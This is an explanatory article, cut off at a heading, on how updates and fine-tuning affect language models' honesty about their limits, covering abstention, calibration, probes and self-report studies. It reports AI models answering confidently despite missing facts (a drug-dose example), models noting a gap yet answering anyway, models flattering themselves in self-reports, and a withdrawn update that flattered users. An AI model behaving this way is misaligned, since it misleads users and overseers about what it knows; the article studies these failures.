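# Keeping a deployed AI model honest about its own limits when it is updated

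## What honesty about limits means, and how deployed models are changed

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind assistants such as ChatGPT, will answer almost any question, even when it has no way of knowing the answer. Developers and outside researchers therefore test whether a model admits what it does not know, and whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Companies change their deployed models many times a year, often without changing the name, so a model that passed such a test in one version may fail it in the next.

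Suppose a nurse asks an assistant for a child's dose of a drug that doctors give at 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, but leaves out the child's weight. No model can work out the dose without it. The old version of the assistant replies that it needs the weight, but the new version replies "300 milligrams", which would be right for a child of 20 kilograms and two and a half times the right dose for a child of 8 kilograms.

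Such answers are easy to provoke. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) took 50 conversations from HealthBench, a public collection of health questions, and removed the second half of the user's last message. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then replied. In a sample of 50 replies, four AI judges found on average that 24% gave a confident answer as if nothing were missing. Three doctors, one of them Afrasyab, put the share at 46% by majority verdict. The cuts were crude, and 14 of the 33 distinct messages in the sample could still be answered. Among the 28 replies to messages that had lost important clinical facts, the doctors' figure was 50%. Afrasyab tested one version of each model, so the results show how common the failure is but not how an update affects it.

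### Knowing a limit and stating it

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, divide honesty into two abilities. Self-knowledge is a model's ability to tell what it can answer correctly from what it cannot. Self-expression is its ability to state faithfully what it has registered. The version that answered "300 milligrams" may have failed at either. It may no longer register that the weight is missing, or it may register the gap and give a number anyway, and the nurse sees the same reply in both cases.

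There is good evidence that the second kind of failure is real. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models problems that lacked a necessary premise. An AI judge, which they checked against human annotators, read the reasoning each model wrote before its answer. One model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, declined to answer only 21.1% of these problems. After training on problems of this type, it noted the missing information in 77.8% of cases but declined to answer in only 63.6%. So on at least 14% of the problems, the model wrote that something was missing and still gave a definite answer. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of what a model detects, and if the model sometimes detects a gap without writing so, the true mismatch is larger.

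### Abstention and refusal

Abstention means declining to give a definite answer because nobody could answer the question as it stands, or because the model does not know. Under the grading rules of *AbstentionBench* (2025), a set of test questions for this behaviour, a model can abstain by saying it doesn't know, asking for clarification or setting out several perspectives, but a single answer with no disclaimer fails. By that standard, a table of doses for different body weights would probably count as a good reply to the nurse.

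Refusal means declining a request because it is harmful or forbidden. If someone asks the same assistant how much of the drug would kill a child, it should decline even if it knows the answer. Much of the literature groups the two together. In *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues define abstention as any refusal to answer, whether because the question has no answer as posed, the model lacks the knowledge, or an answer would conflict with human values. This broad definition suits a survey of methods because one mechanism can serve all three purposes.

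A single count of all declined requests is too broad for tracking updates. In February 2026 Apple changed the guardrails around its on-device language model so that they would block harmless content less often. A change like that should lower the number of refusals, but there is no reason to expect it to improve the model's ability to detect gaps in its knowledge. A tester who uses the single count could mistake a drop in abstentions, where the model declines because it lacks the answer, for a welcome drop in needless refusals.

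An update can also remove some reasons for abstaining but not others. A question that lacks a necessary fact, like the nurse's, is unanswerable for every version, so the right reply stays the same. But a later version may have learned the answer to a question about an obscure drug. Li and colleagues describe a testing method that allows for this, in which the tester samples several answers to each question from the model and counts the question as known if the share of correct answers passes a set level. The list of questions on which the model should abstain then applies only to the version tested, so the tester has to remake it after an update.

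### Calibration and how to measure it

Many systems attach a confidence level to an answer, taken from the model's own words ("I am 80% sure") or from the probabilities it assigns to the words it produces. Calibration is the agreement between that confidence and the model's accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence.

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts *N* answers into *M* bins of equal width according to their confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy inside each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

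$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here |*B<sub>m</sub>*| is the number of answers in bin *m*, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their average confidence. Take 100 answers and three bins:

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 to 1/3 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
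| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.14. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the model is 90% confident and right 70% of the time.

Li and colleagues note that the result depends on the choice of bins. With a single bin for all 100 answers, average confidence is 0.64, accuracy is 0.52, and the ECE falls to 0.12, although no answer has changed. The ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A new version that was 75% confident in the top bin and right 95% of the time would have the same gap of 0.20 as the old version, but it would be underconfident rather than overconfident.

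Confidence scores can also have a low ECE without being useful. If a model attaches 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time, its ECE is zero, but its scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. An abstention threshold, the score below which a system withholds an answer or passes it to a person, would then keep either all of the answers or none. Li and colleagues therefore treat how well scores separate right from wrong answers as a distinct property, with its own measures.

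### The kinds of update

Pre-training on a very large body of text produces a base model, whose knowledge is stored in billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, usually by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects example requests with good replies and adjusts the weights to make such replies more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Apple used both methods for the models described in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), and most large developers use both too.

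An update is any change to what users get under a model's name, and it can be made at any of these stages or after them.

| Update | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| New base model | All the weights, and so what the model knows | Sometimes only the product name |
| New post-training on the same base | Tone, stated confidence, readiness to abstain or refuse | Most of the knowledge from pre-training |
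| A customer's fine-tune | The weights, or a small set of extra weights (an adapter), to suit the customer's examples | The provider's original model, which other customers still use |
| Distillation | The model itself: a new one, usually smaller, learns to imitate the old one's outputs | Much of the old model's manner of answering |
| Compression to lower numerical precision | The exactness of each weight, for instance 4 bits in place of 16 | The size of the network and, approximately, its weights |
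| New system prompt | The standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation | All the weights |
| Changed reasoning setting | How long the model works on a problem before it answers | The weights and the instructions |

A provider can change a model's system prompt or reasoning settings at short notice because neither change requires training. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record examples of both. On January 22, 2026, the company changed the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant through its system prompt. On January 10, it had lowered two of the thinking-time settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking and, in the process, mistakenly lowered a third, Extended, which it restored on February 4. For more than three weeks, people who had chosen Extended got less reasoning than before under the same label.

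Other entries in the notes describe the effects of an update but not the method. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant on May 28, 2026, in ChatGPT and for developers, to make its replies easier to read. In the March 3 entry for GPT-5.3 Instant, the company promised more accurate answers and fewer unnecessary caveats. Cutting caveats could help or hurt honesty about limits, since a caveat may be padding or may be where the model points out that the weight is missing. The entry gives no figures on abstention. Providers also don't always foresee what an update will do. OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users.

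### Snapshots, aliases and updates that nobody can decline

Developers who build products on a model access it through the provider's API and name the version they want. A snapshot is a fixed version, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page presents as a way to keep performance and behaviour consistent. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a newer version. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the alias "chat-latest" moved to a new snapshot on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. Google replaces the model behind its "latest" aliases at each release and gives two weeks' notice by email.

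A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a snapshot whose weights and configuration never change. Anthropic warns that even a snapshot can occasionally show minor differences in behaviour after updates to the software around it, which includes the safety classifiers and the code that picks each word from the model's probabilities. Faults in the surrounding software can matter too. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna received images, kept both names, and advised developers whose products use images to rerun their evaluations.

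Choosing a snapshot only postpones the next update. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists shutdown dates for models and recommends a replacement for each. In the forum post *Clarification needed*, a developer quotes one of these notices. Their product ran on the GPT-5 mini snapshot of August 7, 2025, which shuts down on December 10, 2026, sixteen months later.

Developers who use Apple's on-device model get even less time. The model is part of the operating system on phones and computers, and other companies' apps can use it. In the forum thread *For Model Control & Metadata*, a developer asked how to keep an app on one version, and an Apple engineer answered that there is currently no way to do so. An app also cannot look up which version it is using, according to the thread *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning*. When Apple released a new model in February 2026, each person's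 apps switched to it when that person installed iOS 26.4, so two users of the same app could get answers from different models on the same day.

Updates also affected customers who had fine-tuned a model themselves. Apple used to offer a toolkit, *Foundation Models adapter training*, that let developers train adapters to teach the on-device model skills for their apps. In the thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a developer recounts that each adapter worked with only one version of the model and had to be retrained whenever the base model changed. Apple replied that it had ended support for adapters with version 27 of its operating systems.

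Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* instead tells developers to record the old model's responses to their prompts and compare them with the new model's. This is sensible, but it puts the work on developers, and any who didn't save the old responses must find a device that still runs the old system.

### What a test result covers

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives a rule for models that do not learn while in use: an evaluation remains valid until the next update, when evaluators test again. If "update" means only new weights, this rule treats evaluations as valid for too long, as the reduced thinking time and the image bug both show. A test result describes one version in one configuration, which includes the system prompt, the reasoning setting and the surrounding software. Applying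 that result to the next version is an inference that needs evidence.

How much evidence a tester needs depends on what changed. If the provider has rewritten only the system prompt, the weights still hold the same knowledge, and the tester can concentrate on expression. For example, an instruction to keep replies short might stop the model from asking for the child's weight. If the base model has changed, there is little reason to assume that either self-knowledge or expression is unchanged. Most updates fall between these cases, and providers seldom describe them in enough detail for a customer to tell where.

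## What fine-tuning does to a model's knowledge of its limits and its statements about itself

Suppose the nurse's hospital fine-tunes its assistant on thousands of pharmacology questions, each with a short, definite answer. The assistant may get better at pharmacology, but it may also stop asking for a patient's weight when it is missing, because nothing in the new examples rewards asking. The hospital would then want to know whether the model still detects that the weight is missing. It might also want to know whether asking the model about its own behaviour could have revealed the change.

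### Abstentions lost and regained

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, studied this kind of loss in small models whose weights anyone can download. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant from Meta with 8 billion weights, on factual questions from the HotpotQA dataset. They measured its honesty on FalseQA, where some questions rest on a false premise ("How many eyes does the sun have?" would be one) and a good reply doesn't accept the premise. The model's honesty fell substantially as fine-tuning continued.

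Shi and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned model on examples that teach it to say "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. Its honesty recovered after only 60 training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. They took this speed as a sign that fine-tuning had damaged the model's ability to express what it knows about its limits, but not the knowledge itself. That is a reasonable guess, but a model can also quickly learn to decline more questions of every kind, so they also examined the model's internals.

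### What a linear probe reads

While a model processes a question, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that takes this list as its input. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

$$p(\text{unanswerable}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

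Here *h* is the hidden state, and the researcher fits *w* and *b* on questions already labelled answerable or unanswerable, without changing the language model. The usual score is the AUROC (or AUC), the chance that the probe gives a random unanswerable question a higher probability than a random answerable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If such a simple classifier succeeds, the hidden state must contain the information it needs in an accessible form.

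Shi and colleagues trained probes on the fine-tuned model's hidden states and got high scores at every layer. They also trained probes on the original model and applied them, unchanged, to the fine-tuned one. The scores of these probes stayed high, which suggests that fine-tuning had neither erased the signal nor moved it elsewhere in the hidden state. The result was the same whether the fine-tuning had trained an adapter or changed all the weights.

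### Repairing the fine-tuned model

If only expression is damaged, a small repair might be enough. Shi and colleagues call theirs honesty-critical neurons restoration, or HCNR. A neuron here is the set of weights that produces one number in a layer's output. The method begins by estimating how much each neuron matters for honesty and for the task, from 128 examples of each:

$$s_{j,k} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{j,k}}\right)^2\right]$$

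*W<sub>j,k</sub>* stands for the weights of neuron *k* in layer *j*, *D* for the set of examples, and the loss 𝓛 for the model's error on them. A high score means a small change to the neuron's weights would change the error a lot. The derivation assumes that the original model had already minimised its honesty error and that fine-tuning moves weights in random directions. But fine-tuning moves them in whatever direction helps the task, so the score is only a rough guide.

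The method then combines the two scores into a priority that favours neurons important for honesty and unimportant for the task:

$$r_{j,k} = s^{\text{hon}}_{j,k} \cdot \log\frac{s^{\text{hon}}_{j,k}}{s^{\text{task}}_{j,k}}$$

A neuron that scores 4 for honesty and 1 for the task gets a priority of about 5.5, while one that scores 4 for both gets zero because resetting it would reduce task performance too much. HCNR takes the half of the neurons in each layer with the highest priority as candidates, then picks the 40% of layers in which fine-tuning moved the candidates furthest from their original values. The candidates in those layers hold about 20% of the model's weights, which HCNR resets to their values before fine-tuning.

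The restored neurons no longer match the neurons around them, which keep their fine-tuned values, and this mismatch brings back some of the honesty error. HCNR therefore adds a correction to the restored weights to bring each layer's output on the honesty examples closer to the original model's. It calculates the correction from how sensitive that output is to each weight.

Shi and colleagues compared the repair with five others on FalseQA and four similar question sets. The F1 score combines the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains with the share of its abstentions that are justified. The gap, which they call Refusal Δ, is the abstention rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones, in percentage points.

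| Repair of the HotpotQA model | F1, FalseQA | Gap, FalseQA | Mean F1, five sets | Mean gap, five sets | HotpotQA accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 56.5 | 23.3 | 52.0 | 31.1 | 30.65 |
| Examples of abstention in the prompt | 16.2 | 7.1 | 25.6 | 14.3 | 30.65 |
| Fine-tuning on "I don't know" examples | 68.6 | 20.9 | 70.6 | 33.4 | 27.05 |
| The same examples mixed into the HotpotQA fine-tune | 67.1 | 2.3 | 63.7 | 5.7 | 29.15 |
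| Preference training (DPO) | 69.1 | 25.8 | 71.5 | 37.4 | 29.00 |
| Preference training (ORPO) | 65.8 | 23.7 | 70.3 | 39.9 | 29.60 |
| HCNR | 68.3 | 17.6 | 72.8 | 42.6 | 30.30 |

DPO and ORPO train on pairs of a better and a worse reply. HCNR had the best averages and lost only 0.35 points of task accuracy. It needed 256 examples and about four minutes, while DPO, ORPO and plain fine-tuning on "I don't know" examples needed 5,000 to 9,000 examples and between 9 and 43 minutes. When the fine-tuning data was medical exam questions, HCNR again had the best averages, with a mean F1 of 73.0 against 70.1 for ORPO and a mean gap of 46.2 against 44.0.

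According to the abstract, the repair recovers 33.25% of the lost honesty. But the main comparison leaves out the original model's scores, so it doesn't show how close the repaired model comes to the original.

The FalseQA columns also call for some caution. If a test has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, and a model declines a share *a* of the unanswerable and *b* of the answerable ones, then

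$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{1 + a + b}$$

A model that declines everything therefore scores 67. The model whose HotpotQA fine-tune included "I don't know" examples has almost exactly this score on FalseQA and a gap of only 2.3, so it must be declining nearly every question. For the other rows, we can solve for *a* and *b* if we assume that half of FalseQA's questions have false premises. By this estimate, the model declined about 50% of the false-premise questions and 26% of the sound ones before the HCNR repair, and about 89% and 71% after it. The repaired model abstained much more often but was worse at telling the two kinds of question apart. HCNR also narrowed the FalseQA gap after the medical fine-tune, from 28.6 to 25.7, but it widened the gap on the other four sets after both fine-tunes.

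The chosen neurons are also probably less special than their name suggests. When Shi and colleagues restored the same number of random neurons and kept the correction step, the mean F1 rose from 52.0 to 65.4 and the mean gap from 31.1 to 36.3. That is nearly two thirds of the full method's gain in F1 and a little under half of its gain in the gap. Choosing neurons carefully helps, but much of the benefit comes from undoing the fine-tune in any set of neurons that size and then correcting towards the original model.

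A hospital could use this method only if it had both the original and the fine-tuned weights. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model through a provider's API has neither.

### Does self-knowledge survive?

The probes are the main evidence that a fine-tuned model still knows its limits, but they may be detecting something simpler. False-premise questions often contain odd combinations of words, such as "eyes" and "sun". A probe could learn to spot those combinations, and it would still work on the fine-tuned model as long as that model processed words in much the same way as before. False-premise questions are also unanswerable for everybody, so a probe that detects them doesn't show that the model can recognise when it would get an ordinary question wrong, such as one about an obscure drug.

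*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) shows how easily a probe can mislead. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two copies of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion weights, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. In four of the five models, a probe could separate the two copies' hidden states perfectly by the third layer. As a control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two further copies on random data unrelated to honesty. Probes could tell these apart almost as well, with AUCs of 0.99 to 1.00. Fine-tuning evidently changes hidden states in ways a probe can detect, whatever the training data contain.

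This fingerprint is a serious problem for any study that compares two fine-tuned models. It is less of a problem for Shi and colleagues, who use probes to distinguish two kinds of question within a single model. Every question passes through the same altered weights, so a trace common to all of them can't explain why the probes separate the two kinds. If anything, the fingerprint should have made it harder to transfer probes from the original model.

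Another of Zolfaghari's tests is more relevant to the FalseQA result. When the same probes were tested on reworded versions of the questions, their AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, barely above chance. Zolfaghari acknowledges that the adapters in this test may have had a different training configuration from those in the main experiment, and the probes were meant to detect something other than unanswerable questions. Still, a probe that looks perfect on one set of questions can depend heavily on their exact wording. Testing Shi and colleagues' probes on reworded FalseQA questions would show whether theirs do too.

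A probe also can't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Zolfaghari tried to test this by pushing a model's hidden states along the direction the probe had found, but the effects were small and inconsistent, and the text often broke down into repetition. Shi and colleagues have better causal evidence, since restoring weights changed how often their model abstained.

Together, these findings make it plausible that a fine-tuned model can keep a signal that something is wrong with a question after its answers stop reflecting it. Gu and colleagues found the same mismatch in written reasoning, where a model wrote that a premise was missing and answered anyway. There is much less evidence that a model keeps a signal for gaps in its own knowledge. To test that, a researcher could label questions by whether the fine-tuned model answers them correctly over several attempts, train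 a probe on questions from one subject, and test it on reworded questions from another.

### Asking a model how it behaves

Probes need access to the weights, so a customer without that access might instead ask the updated model how it behaves. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how reliable such answers are, using nine evaluations of behaviours such as giving in to pressure, misusing tools and lying. It covered six small and medium-sized models and three frontier models. Each frontier model was run both with and without reasoning, making twelve entries in total.

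Each evaluation covers many conditions. In the test of whether the model gives in to pressure, for instance, the conditions are school and university subjects, and the researchers measure how often the model abandons a correct answer in each subject when the user objects. They then ask the model to predict these rates and calculate the correlation between its predictions and the measurements. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the measured rates, and a correlation of zero would mean that they don't help identify which conditions are worse.

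| Basis of the prediction | Mean correlation |
|---|---:|
| A description of the situation; question about the model itself | 0.04 |
| The same description; question about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's own measured record on other conditions | 0.19 |
| The same record, read by a different model | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions; question about the model itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions; question about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
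| The exact test questions; other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| The other models' measured behaviour, with no question asked | 0.53 |

Predictions improved with more information, but not when the question was about the model itself. The two questions did about equally well, since the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error. If the models had privileged knowledge of themselves, the question about "you" should have produced clearly better predictions. The frontier models' self-reports were no better than the smaller models', though the sample was too small to rule out a modest improvement.

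None of the nine evaluations measures abstention. In the closest one, the model predicts its own accuracy in each subject, and plain self-reports had a correlation of 0.06 with actual accuracy. Models mostly do worst in the same subjects, so the average accuracy of the other models predicted a given model's accuracy with a correlation of 0.83. The self-reports did not reflect even this shared pattern.

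The one consistent effect of the word "you" was to make models' predictions about themselves more favorable. Where a high rate would be harmful, models gave themselves rates 15 percentage points lower, on average, than they gave AI agents in general. On the accuracy test, they predicted higher scores for themselves. A user who asks about a model's limits should therefore expect it to overstate what it can do.

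### Training a model to predict itself

Training can improve self-prediction, at least for simple properties of a single reply. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on questions about their own replies, such as what the second character of their reply to a given prompt would be. They also trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own replies with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's with only 31.8%. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Because both models were trained on the same facts, these gaps suggest that self-prediction relies on more than patterns in the training examples.

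Binder and colleagues then took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any new questions about itself. On prompts where its replies had changed, it predicted its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Its predictions had partly adjusted to the update, but nearly two thirds of them were still wrong.

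The advantage disappeared on harder questions. Models couldn't predict the length of their own replies or the sentiment of a film review they would write. When predicting whether Llama would change its answer after the user said "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time. Researchers also dispute what a self-advantage proves, since one model may predict another poorly simply because the two are different. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controlled for how similar two models' internal predictions are and concluded that models do not introspect about grammar and other knowledge of language.

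The version of this experiment most relevant to honesty about limits tests whether a model can predict which of its own answers will be correct better than another model can predict them. Binder and colleagues cite one such test. Kadavath and colleagues ran it in 2022 on models of about GPT-3's level, and the results were mixed but mostly positive.

Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training with four newer models. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy at predicting single replies rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its plain self-reports about rates of behaviour barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the model already computes its next reply when it is asked the question, so training only has to teach it to report that reply, whereas no single computation contains a rate over hundreds of different situations. This hypothesis would explain how both studies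 can be right.

They also tried training models on the rates directly, and ran into a further problem. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 83 out of 100 questions of some kind, and the researcher fine-tunes it to reply "83" when asked how often it would say yes. This training changes the same weights that produce the yes-or-no answers, so afterwards the model may say yes to only 70 of the questions, and "83" describes only the previous version. The researcher can measure again and retrain with "70", but that changes the behaviour again. The process ends only if a round of training happens to leave the behaviour unchanged.

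Training a model to predict its own behaviour can leave it describing how it behaved before the training, but doesn't always. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the record it had learned from and 0.85 with its new behaviour. Llama-3.3-70B's behaviour changed most, and its predictions fitted the new behaviour better than the old record, at 0.93 against 0.74, although Blandfort and Pawar, who report these figures, say it too described its former self better. Finding out which behaviour a model is describing requires measuring its behaviour again after training.

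Even a real improvement in self-reports can be misleading. In one of the nine evaluations, self-reports got better after training partly because the models' behaviour had become more typical and so easier for anyone to predict.

### Reports about internal states

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested whether a model can notice what is happening inside it. Lindsey added the pattern of activity that represents a concept, such as "bread", to a model's hidden state in the middle of a conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the intrusion before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. Claude models sometimes succeeded, which is hard to explain if they were only giving a generic description of AI assistants. Anthropic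 stresses that the ability is unreliable and depends heavily on context.

Later experiments on open-weight models link the ability to particular stages of training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) ran the test on successive checkpoints of one model, OLMo-3.1-32B. After pre-training, and again after supervised fine-tuning, the model reported injected thoughts at least as often when none had been injected as when one had. It reported them more often when one had been injected, by about 10 percentage points, only after preference training with DPO. In another model, Gemma3-27B, removing the internal direction associated with refusals raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false-alarm rate from zero to 7.3%.

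An update can therefore change how well a model reports on itself, separately from its other effects. A provider that adjusts refusals might also make the model more or less likely to say that it notices something unusual, and a tester could mistake this for a change in what the model detects. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found a similar gap between what a model detects and what it reports in another open-weight model, Qwen-32B. The probabilities the model assigned to possible answers showed that it had detected the injection, but the answers it gave usually denied it.

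### Asking an updated model whether it has changed

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, tested whether fine-tuned models can report how fine-tuning changed them. They collected 213 published fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, made for a wide range of purposes. Using 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, they measured whether each fine-tune had become safer than its original model, riskier, or stayed about the same, and then asked the fine-tuned models which had happened. On the main test set, the Qwen models answered correctly 12.9% of the time and the Gemma models 29.4%, both below the one-third expected from random guessing. The test concerned compliance with harmful requests. Results might differ if models were asked whether they had become less likely to abstain, but there is no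 obvious reason to expect better ones.

The results are better when a fine-tune teaches a specific behaviour and researchers train the model to describe it. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Betley and colleagues (2025), in which models fine-tuned to behave in a certain way could sometimes, but not reliably, describe that behaviour without further help. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) traced this ability to very small changes in a model and found that it doesn't carry over from one domain to another.

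To make such reports more dependable, Shenoy and colleagues built on a method from *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model to have known behaviours, then trained a single adapter to make each copy describe its own behaviour when attached. Qwen3 models named their behaviour less than 10% of the time without the adapter. With it, the 14-billion-weight version was right 77.3% of the time about behaviours the adapter had not seen in training.

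The adapter's main weakness is false reports. It tends to falsely report a behaviour drawn from its training examples when a model has none of the behaviours it was trained to report. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, also found that it missed some hidden behaviours and reported wrong ones instead. Their adapter detected all seven behaviours they implanted and made about half as many false reports.

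Side effects of fine-tuning are harder to report than deliberately implanted behaviours. Yoshida and colleagues trained adapters to report them too, and the best one named the right direction in 72.6% of Qwen cases and 60.6% of Gemma cases. But always giving the most common answer in the training data would have scored 64.6% and 53.7%, and a simple probe scored 66.4% and 50.9%.

Asking the assistant about its own behaviour therefore gives the hospital almost no useful evidence. An updated model has no record of how its predecessor behaved unless somebody supplies one, and its account of its present behaviour is mostly a favourable description of AI assistants in general. If the nurse asks whether it still checks for missing information, it will probably say yes whether or not it does. The hospital would learn more by giving the old and new versions the same dosing questions with the patients'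 weights left out, and counting how often each version asks for them. If the hospital has the model's weights, it could use a trained adapter or a probe to suggest other behaviours to check, but each suggestion would need its own test before anyone relied on it.

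## Why reinforcement learning and reasoning training can reward guessing

When a provider gives its own model another round of reinforcement learning, the changes reach everyone who uses that model, whereas a customer's fine-tune affects only that customer's model. The usual scoring in this reinforcement learning gives a model no credit for admitting that it doesn't know.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

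*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that awards 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being right about each of 100 obscure drugs. It would score 10 points on average if it guessed every time and none if it always said "I don't know." Under this scoring, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right.

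Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the deduction in the question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues also made the argument in *Nature* in May 2026, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

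Benchmarks affect a model's weights indirectly, because developers favour training methods that raise benchmark scores. Much reinforcement learning also uses the same scoring directly, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the model writes several replies to each question, and training makes the replies with above-average rewards more likely. An abstention earns 0, so its reward is never above average and training never favours it. Suppose one of eight replies is a lucky guess, five are wrong and two say "I don't know". Only the guess beats the average, so it becomes more likely and the abstentions become less likely. If all eight replies are wrong or abstain, they have the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question.

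### The GPT-4 curves and later measurements

Base models tend to be better calibrated than the assistants made from them. Pre-training penalises a model for assigning the wrong probabilities to text, so if a base model were consistently overconfident, scaling down its probabilities would reduce the penalty. The best-known evidence is a pair of plots that Kalai and colleagues reprint from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report. On multiple-choice questions, the pre-trained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after reinforcement learning.

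GPT-4 is several generations old, but later studies found that open models changed in the same direction. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, gave 22,267 factual questions to five base models and to the assistants made from them. They counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose words had an average probability of at least 95%. Each base model made between 38 and 104 of these errors, while each assistant made between 560 and 2,061. Expected calibration error rose from 0.018 in the base Llama-3.1-8B to 0.262 in its assistant version.

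Part of this increase comes from the chat format, the markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's. Huang and colleagues tested three of the assistants with and without it:

| Confident errors | Base model | Assistant, chat format | Assistant, plain text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |

Their counts don't support their conclusion that changes to the weights account for most of the increase. Without the chat format, about half of the increase remained in Mistral, a third in Qwen and only 15% in Llama. Post-training did change the weights in a way that increased overconfidence, but a provider could also change a model's confidence considerably by changing the format around the user's words.

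Post-training may destroy a model's information about which answers are likely to be right, or it may only exaggerate the model's confidence, which a developer can correct. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared successive training stages of four open models. Between supervised fine-tuning and preference training, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 9.3 percentage points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. But after Moon rescaled each model's probabilities with a single fitted number, models from both stages had similar calibration errors and separated right from wrong answers about equally well. This suggests that, on these questions, preference training mostly exaggerated the models' confidence.

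The results for open-ended questions are less encouraging. Huang and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and treated disagreement among them as a sign of error. This separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in assistants, which is barely better than chance. The assistants often gave the same false answer in every sample.

### What AbstentionBench found

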